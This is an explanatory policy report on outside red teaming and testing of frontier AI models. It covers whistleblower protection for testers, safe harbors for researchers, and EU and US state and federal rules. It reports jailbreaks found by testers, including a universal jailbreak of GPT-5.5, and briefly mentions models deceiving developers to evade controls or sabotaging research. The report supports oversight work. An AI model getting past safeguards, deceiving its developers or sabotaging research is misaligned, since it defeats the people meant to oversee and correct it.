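Labenz had early access to GPT-4 as a customer. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and then worked on it for two months, 80 hours a week, without pay. By his account, only about half the participants were engaged, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. The first version of the model attempted any request, however harmful. OpenAI later supplied a version that was meant to refuse unsafe requests, but it failed one of the most obvious tests.

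He told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because it would do far more good than harm. But he also said that the company didn't have the model under control, and that the next one might be too dangerous to release unless safety methods improved. When he asked, OpenAI wouldn't say whether GPT-4 had to meet any set conditions before release, or what would happen if the company couldn't control a stronger model.

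Labenz asked a few friends in AI safety research for advice, and they suggested that he talk to OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Meanwhile, another red teamer he had consulted reported him to OpenAI's staff, who removed Labenz from the project for talking to people outside the company. Staff also told the board member that he couldn't be trusted. She thanked him and said she would pursue the matter internally.

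Labenz's account doesn't make clear which conversations OpenAI objected to. Objecting to his conversations with friends would be reasonable, because a company can't run a confidential test if testers discuss the model with people they know. That reason doesn't apply to a board member, because the board's job is to supervise the staff who were running the test.

He thought about going to the press or to Congress, but decided to wait. A few weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better safeguards than he had seen, and he gave the company the benefit of the doubt. By late 2023 he thought it had struck "an impressive balance" between spreading the technology and investing in safety, although he also wrote that it had never really got GPT-4 under control. He had kept quiet partly to avoid publicising criminal uses and partly because he feared damaging his relationship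 with OpenAI. That fear might have kept him quiet even if he had been legally free to speak.

### Where a tester can take an alarming finding

A tester normally reports first to the staff who run the test. This works well for technical faults, which the staff can often get fixed. It works less well when the tester is worried about the company's plans, as Labenz was, because the staff may not be free to discuss them and may have no power to change them.

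The board member in Labenz's story relied on the staff to tell her whether he was credible, even though he was complaining about their work. A tester with a formal right to approach the board would be harder to dismiss. Transluce has something close to this at OpenAI, where it can take its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee. An individual expert would need a similar right in their contract. Labenz hoped that the newer testing organisations would be "savvy enough" to negotiate such protections.

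Resigning draws attention to an employee's warning but doesn't release them from their duty of confidentiality. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Outside testers usually have less to lose by quitting, but their departure will attract less attention.

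A tester can also publish in breach of the contract. The company could then sue, and would almost certainly end the tester's access. Other companies might also refuse to work with the tester. This route is the most likely to help attackers, because nobody else has checked the text for dangerous details. It is hard to justify unless the danger is serious and the other routes have failed or would take too long. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law should protect public disclosure under roughly these conditions.

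Telling a regulator in private avoids many of these problems. Officials can examine the evidence without publishing it, and they don't depend on the company for access to its next model. The tester's protection from retaliation depends on whistleblower law.

### Whistleblower law in the United States

The United States has no single whistleblower law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the federal law that protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public covers only government employees. Private-sector workers are generally protected only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of lawbreaking. These rules suit AI badly because a company may break no law by training a dangerous model. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee if they had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in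 and warned the government.

California's SB 53 protects warnings about AI safety only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A tester who finds that a model can break into hospital networks may not know whether the harm would be that large.

The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger from AI. They could report to a manager with the authority to act, a regulator, the Attorney General or a member of Congress. The company could not use an NDA to punish a protected report. Someone who lost a job in retaliation could get it back, with double the lost pay.

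In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft from the same month, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

Gitau and colleagues work for two organisations that want Congress to pass Grassley's bill, but they think it has a serious flaw. The bill protects a report of danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to that danger. They say that no comparable federal law has this condition, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. In Labenz's case, OpenAI thanked him for his feedback, went on improving its safeguards and tried them first on a weaker model. Its lawyers could have argued that this was an appropriate response, and a court would have had to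 judge much of OpenAI's safety work to decide whether Labenz had any protection.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she disputes. Under Grassley's bill, a whistleblower would only have to show that the report contributed to the punishment. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation if the punishment came within 90 days of the report, unless the company could show otherwise.

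### Does the bill cover outside testers?

The U.S. Senate bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Gitau and colleagues would add anyone who has access, under a written agreement with the company, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. The table shows how each version would apply to different kinds of tester.

| Tester | Bill as introduced | With the proposed change |
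|---|---|---|
| **Company employee** | Covered | Covered |
| **Expert hired as an independent contractor** | Covered | Covered |
| **Employee of an outside evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research** | Not covered against the AI company | Covered if there is a written agreement |
| **Unpaid individual, such as Labenz** | Doubtful | Covered if there is a written agreement |
| **Researcher using the public product** | Not covered | Not covered |

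The third row shows the most important gap. An evaluator's staff may be the first outsiders to see that a company has reported its test results selectively or misled a regulator. But they work for the evaluator, which often has an unpaid partnership with the company, so they are neither the company's employees nor its contractors.

Adding these researchers to the list would not be enough. If a METR employee criticised Anthropic, METR would have little reason to dismiss them. Anthropic would be more likely to retaliate by ending its work with METR, which reinstatement and back pay would not remedy. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the law to protect organisations as well as individuals, and to apply to any company that can influence a tester's work through a written contract. They also want courts to be able to intervene once there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. The most useful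 order for an evaluator would preserve its access until the case was decided.

Some whistleblower protections already extend beyond a company's own employees. Congress has protected whistleblowers who work for federal contractors since 2013. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protecting people who report fraud at publicly traded companies also covers employees of those companies' contractors. Once Anthropic sells shares to the public, that ruling might help an evaluator who reports that the company has misled investors about safety, if a court accepts that an unpaid evaluator is a contractor. It would not help an evaluator who reports only that a model is dangerous.

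Companies admit evaluators voluntarily, and they may admit fewer if the strongest protections let a court stop them from ending the arrangement. A law that protected only confidential reports to officials would worry companies less, and it would still have given Labenz a protected way to report his concerns.

### Testers with no contract

A researcher who opens an ordinary account usually hasn't signed an NDA, but must accept the company's terms of service. These often prohibit what red teamers do, such as trying to get harmful answers. Companies need such terms so that they can remove criminals. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the terms also discourage honest research, because a company can close a researcher's account without explanation or even sue.

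Researchers are known to have lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its product copied existing images. The company gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars.

It is hard to say how much research these terms have prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied on their own experience and informal conversations with other researchers, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people who were too worried to start. They say OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But researchers may need the same account for all their other work, so even a small chance of losing it can put them off. Some researchers chose less sensitive subjects or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama models,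 which they could download and test without risking an account.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. The first is a *legal safe harbor*, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. Researchers would have to report problems promptly, avoid harming users or taking their data, and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic were the sole judges under their security research policies at the time. A company's promise couldn't protect researchers from prosecution. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but its definition doesn't clearly include testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice.

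The second promise is a *technical safe harbor*, which protects researchers' accounts. A company could let universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Or it could give researchers who lose their accounts a transparent way to appeal, and reinstate those who acted in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues argue that this protection would not give criminals an excuse, because it depends on how people behaved, which someone can judge afterwards. That is convincing for lawsuits, which come afterwards anyway. It is less convincing for account access, because a company must decide at once whether to stop a conversation about biological weapons, and a dishonest user could have the answers long before any appeal. Advance approval seems better for the most dangerous subjects, and an appeal may be enough for the rest. However, as Longpre and colleagues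 recognise, a company might approve only universities and nonprofits that are unlikely to criticise it.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Some researchers also worried about copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and an AI model might count as such a work. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss requested one for research into bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council (HPC), the security company HackerOne and others supported him, and wanted the exemption to cover research into other harmful outputs. In August, HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued that the lack of legal protection was discouraging this research.

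The head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the request. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the decision, adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

Her reasons were better news for researchers than the refusal itself. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she went through the three kinds of barrier that researchers had described and found that section 1201 probably didn't apply to what they were doing:

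- **Account logins** do control access to a work, but most courts have held that someone who uses valid login details isn't getting around the control, even if the use breaks the company's terms.
- **Limits on the number of requests** don't control access in the sense the law means, because they only require users to hold back.
- **Safeguards** don't control access in that sense either. Countless ordinary prompts pass through them, and she saw no evidence that the system processes a jailbreak prompt any differently.

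Perlmutter concluded that the real obstacles were the companies' terms and their control of their platforms, which an exemption could not change. She cited Longpre and colleagues' own point that legal protection doesn't stop a company from suspending an account.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed this reasoning because the Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the office to confirm that such research doesn't violate section 1201. But the reasoning only partly reassures testers. Perlmutter based her view on the evidence in front of her and said she was not approving the researchers' conduct, and a court might disagree with her. A company could also try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers.

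Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Perlmutter thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with the issue. The next round of exemptions is under way, and the first comments are due on 7 December 2026. But an exemption would add little protection if Perlmutter was right about the law.

### What companies have adopted

OpenAI responded to an early draft from Longpre and colleagues by extending its safe harbor for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although it remained unclear exactly what these terms covered. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter asking the whole industry for similar protection.

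In July 2023 many AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection to the people who did so.

Anthropic's open jailbreak programme comes closer to the proposal but covers only one subject, and the biology bounties still require secrecy from researchers. Anyone who reports a jailbreak to Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has to rely on the company's goodwill.

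The reporting tool FLARE-AI gives people somewhere to send a finding in such cases, but it cannot stop the company from closing the sender's account.

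## What do laws and governments require?

Neither US federal law nor the frontier AI laws of California and New York require AI companies to let outsiders test their models. The European Union requires more, though mainly of companies that have signed its code of practice. The table compares the EU's AI Act and code with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text of the RAISE Act.

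| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| **Outside testing** | Optional under the Act, compulsory under the code with exceptions | Optional | Optional |
| **Who chooses the tester** | Developer, but the Commission can appoint experts for its own evaluations | Developer | Developer |
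| **What the regulator gets** | Full report on each model's risks, and serious incidents | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and incidents within 15 days | The same summaries, and incidents within 72 hours |
| **What the public gets** | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risks | The company's safety framework, and summaries of its risk assessments for each new model | The same as in California |
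| **What the company may redact** | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same as in California |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

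Illinois has also enacted a law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two states' laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document "adversarial testing", which includes red teaming, but they can use their own staff. The requirement to use outsiders comes from the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

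Signatories must test a model themselves and also have independent evaluators test it. A signatory can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. If it found none, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The code also limits a company's power to silence testers once a model is on the market. Signatories must give suitable outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' data alone. A signatory can delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of a finding, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing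 would materially increase the risk.

This is coordinated disclosure with a deadline, and it gives testers more freedom than OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which set no time limit on OpenAI's approval. But the company sets the criteria for suitable evaluators, and the deadline doesn't cover unreleased models, so it wouldn't have helped Nathan Labenz, who was testing GPT-4 months before its launch.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU requires disclosure directly to regulators, whereas California requires public reports. Under the code, the European Commission's AI Office receives the company's full report on a model's risks, redacted only where national security law requires it, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, and can restrict the model's availability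 on the European market or withdraw it.

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore argue that a model it uses only internally is outside the Commission's authority, although some of the worst risks may arise from internal use. California's law expressly covers internal use.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though a company could apparently comply by reporting that it used none.

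California's law makes voluntary promises enforceable by requiring a company to follow its own framework. If a company promises outside testing and then skips it, the state's attorney general can sue. This also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million per violation. The EU's would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover.

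California and New York both considered compulsory audits and dropped them. According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, a 2025 draft of SB 53 required yearly third-party audits of whether companies were following their own safety protocols. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law omits the audits that were in earlier drafts.

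Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, California may be able to enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. It cites the state's own expert report, which used the example of the tobacco industry to show that companies can distort public understanding despite the available evidence, and called for independent checks on companies' claims. AEI, however, considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both points have merit. Auditors would have struggled to meet a sudden demand in 2025, but that justifies a later start date, which the California draft already had.

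The state rules on redaction are better than many of the contracts that testers sign. A company that removes something from a document it has to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years. In METR's Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, some redactions went unmarked. The state rules cover only the company's own documents, so a company can still negotiate a veto over what an outside tester writes.

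SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule might cover cases like METR's finding that Anthropic's public Risk Report understated how fast its research was accelerating. Anthropic could probably rely on the exception, since its private central estimate really was just below two.

Companies must report "critical safety incidents", most kinds of which must involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported injuries, so only this exception could cover it, and OpenAI and the state could dispute whether it does.

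The public won't see these reports in either state, because both laws exempt them from public records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. Because only a handful of large companies are involved, these summaries will either be very vague or let readers work out which companies they describe.

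New York's version has the important advantage of giving the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. A new office there, funded by the developers, can consider further reporting and publication requirements. Without waiting for the legislature, it could perhaps require companies to disclose whether a tester had to accept a veto. It is much less clear whether it could require the testing itself.

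### Three proposals in Congress

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which took its main provisions from the draft Great American AI Act. The draft was only seven weeks old, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. It also aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

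Congress then slowed down. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, compared the new version with two other proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December. None of the three is law:

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards.
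- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They would also leave in place stronger state laws, which the FRONTIER Act previously aimed to replace.

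The proposals raise the question of who should do compulsory testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supported the July bill, wants a competitive market of independent verifiers, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. In June, commenting on a different plan for compulsory evaluation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, because there are only about five frontier laboratories.

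The institute's argument about independence is convincing, because a verifier that competes for a company's business has a reason to be lenient. But government testing works only if the government can hire enough good testers. According to the same commentary, an evaluation requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with new models.

### How government institutes get access

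The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British institute has similar arrangements with several companies. These agreements do not give either institute the power to stop a release.

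The institutes report their findings mainly to the developer and their own governments, and publish only some of them. The British institute said in 2024 that it would keep the details of its methods secret so that nobody could game them, and would leave proprietary and security-sensitive information out of its published results. Later that year, the two institutes published detailed joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In other cases, the public learns about their work from the company. In 2025, CAISI privately reported two security flaws in an OpenAI agent. OpenAI fixed them within a business day and later described the episode publicly.

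The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed how little such testing can guarantee. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute rated it the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI released it to the public anyway, relying on safeguards to stop ordinary users from getting help with such attacks.

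The institute tested those safeguards too. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own outside red teamers had confirmed the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not properly test the final version to check this. The public knew that an independent tester had jailbroken an earlier version and that OpenAI considered the new one safe.

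Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the account, complained that OpenAI alone decided whether the evidence was good enough. The company had no duty to wait for the institute or to follow its advice. Hashim didn't conclude that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. The fixes may have worked, and OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts.

The episode also shows the strengths of voluntary testing. The institute found a serious weakness, OpenAI had a chance to fix it, and readers learned about it without learning how to exploit it. A rule that the institute must be able to retest the final version would have closed the main gap, with a short delay. Even if the institute could not block the release, the public would at least know whether the fix worked.

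Voluntary testing also depends on politics. In the same issue, Transformer relayed a report that the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, then reversed the decision while he was starting the job.

### The American government's unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate voluntary system for models with advanced hacking abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to design it. They were to develop classified tests and decide how capable a model must be for the system to cover it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider building up to 30 days of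 government access into their release plans. The order expressly creates no power to license models or require approval for them, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies met their deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in September. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its release. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large companies, which could preview the framework when most open-source developers could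 not.

Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the testing procedure. Publishing how long testing takes, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result would not make the tests easier to pass.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is simply his preferred name for AI.) Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should set up:

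- controls on models during training and use
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of the others

This is a broader promise of outside assessment than either state law contains, and it includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU code. It would also give outsiders a route to the board, whereas Labenz had to find his own. But the auditor's reports go to the board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to share them with the public or the government.

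The accord is also unenforceable. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open whether the measures will later become law.

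The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. Since each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate, that promise adds little to what OpenAI and Anthropic already do. The shared alerts could be more useful, because a company that learned early of another's incident could check its own models for the same behaviour.

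### Telling governments but not the public

Confidential disclosure to a government avoids some of the harm of publication. Officials can read the working details of an attack and compare several companies' training methods without criminals or rivals seeing them. They can also check whether a redaction protects a secret or merely saves the company embarrassment. Companies are likely to share more on these terms. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they told the American government before anyone else.

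How much this achieves depends on what officials receive and what they can do about it. The European AI Office gets the full report on a model and can act against a company that breaks the rules. California's Office of Emergency Services gets the company's summary of its own assessment. Officials who know only what the company chose to include are poorly placed to correct it. METR saw far more than that when it worked inside Anthropic.

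Officials also need the expertise to interpret the evidence. California has given this job to an agency that mostly deals with disasters, and New York to one that supervises banks and insurers. Both can hire specialists, but Ajeya Cotra argued that even specialists don't yet agree on how to measure some of the most serious risks. If a regulator misreads a confidential report, outside scientists can't point out the mistake.

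Governments also have their own interests. Transformer reported in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model, while CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, reportedly had no access. An intelligence agency that learns of a new way to break into networks may prefer to use it rather than warn the networks' owners. Other countries also depend on what the companies and the American government choose to share. Central banks and intelligence agencies abroad worried that they were disadvantaged because Anthropic had limited Mythos to American organisations and the British institute.

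Regulators could remove some of these doubts without publishing any secrets. They could announce that they had read the full version of a report, and say whether they considered the redactions justified and whether the public version gave a fair picture of the risk. METR did roughly this for Anthropic's Risk Report, but only because Anthropic let it. None of the three laws in the table requires a regulator to do so.

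## Under what conditions could large training runs be opened to public red teaming?

No complete scheme exists for letting the public red team a large model while its developer is still training it or using it only internally. Kennedy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that few people had tried to run large-scale public red teaming of any kind. But several people have proposed parts of such a scheme.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who put his OpenAI shares at risk to keep the right to criticise the company, made one of the most concrete proposals in April 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicted that the first AI system to match the best human experts at every mental task would stay secret for months. A few dozen people would work out whether it was safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and officials would decide which of their warnings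 to take seriously. He wanted companies to promise three things:

- to give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model the company still uses internally, for red teaming and safety research
- to publish their best internal test results once their models reach agreed benchmark scores
- to publish an up-to-date safety case (a reasoned argument that the company isn't endangering the public), invite comments on it, and let employees criticise it without clearance

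Kokotajlo thought this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into examining the models and the safety cases. He was less confident about these recommendations than about the danger.

Another idea is to hold a trial-like hearing on an AI model. The American drug regulator, the FDA, sometimes asks a committee to hear a manufacturer and outside experts argue about a new drug. Here, the developer would defend its model, red teamers would argue against it, and the regulator would decide what to allow. The developer would have to answer the red teamers' evidence, which no red teaming contest has required. But the idea doesn't settle who may test the model or how.

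The most radical plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo wrote with five colleagues. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly and make all AI research public. As Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains, anyone could run roughly any experiment that a company's own researchers can run, including further training. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this with three alternatives:

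| Option | Are new training methods safe from the most capable spies? | Can new training runs go ahead? | How well informed is public debate about safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total research transparency** | No | Yes | Very |
| **Filtered transparency** | Partly, depending on the redactions | Yes | Depends on the redactions |
| **Secret training methods** | Perhaps | Yes | Not informed |
| **Shutdown** | No new methods to steal | No | No new safety cases to debate |

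The plan favours the first option, mainly because it would let outsiders properly criticise the safety cases. That option depends on a treaty that doesn't exist, so for now the second is the more realistic basis for public testing.

### Which training runs should count?

Lawmakers have mostly relied on thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below California's 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, also used 10²⁶ and required developers to report red-teaming results for any model above it.

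*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists advantages of measuring training runs by compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, fairly authoritative methods exist for calculating it, and the data centre's operator may be able to check it. The early estimate is especially useful for public red teaming because organisers need time to recruit people. But the report advises against using compute alone, because it is a weak guide to risk and better training methods soon make any threshold outdated.

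Some models that advanced the frontier have already been trained below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than this, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the earlier stage of training. A reply on the same page suggests that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

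The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the lower figure might affect his company more than most, and that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. A lower threshold would help for a while, but if the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as one estimate suggests, developers will need only a tenth as much after about 27 months.

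Companies can also stay under a threshold deliberately. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do so: training a smaller existing model further, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and using more computing power when the model answers. None of the rules it reviews accounts for the last method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators rely on figures the companies report themselves, with no independent technical check.

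*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using log-perplexity to measure how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a better model would score lower. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure.

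A developer could reach a fixed limit on this score quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach a limit 0.05 below its current score in about four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

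Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the score also misses what models learn through reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems and write code. The score is also hard to compare between companies. Another forum user, Davidmanheim (2026), notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a fixed limit than they are. A neutral body could avoid this problem by scoring every model per character on the same private text.

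Kokotajlo's benchmark trigger measures ability more directly than compute does. So does the definition used by Brundage and colleagues, which counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. But nobody knows a model's scores before training it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about compute thresholds, and suggests combining them with test results. That combination seems best for public red teaming. A company planning a run above 10²⁵ operations could be required to give notice, and the results of tests on an early checkpoint could then determine whether to involve the public. A model that scored near the frontier would qualify even if it had used less compute.

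### When should testing start?

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a frontier model can cause harm before its release. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it in secret, or it could sabotage the company's research. METR compared such a model to a dangerous pathogen, which needs strict precautions long before anyone uses it outside the laboratory, rather than to a car, which can be tested just before sale because it mainly endangers its users. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

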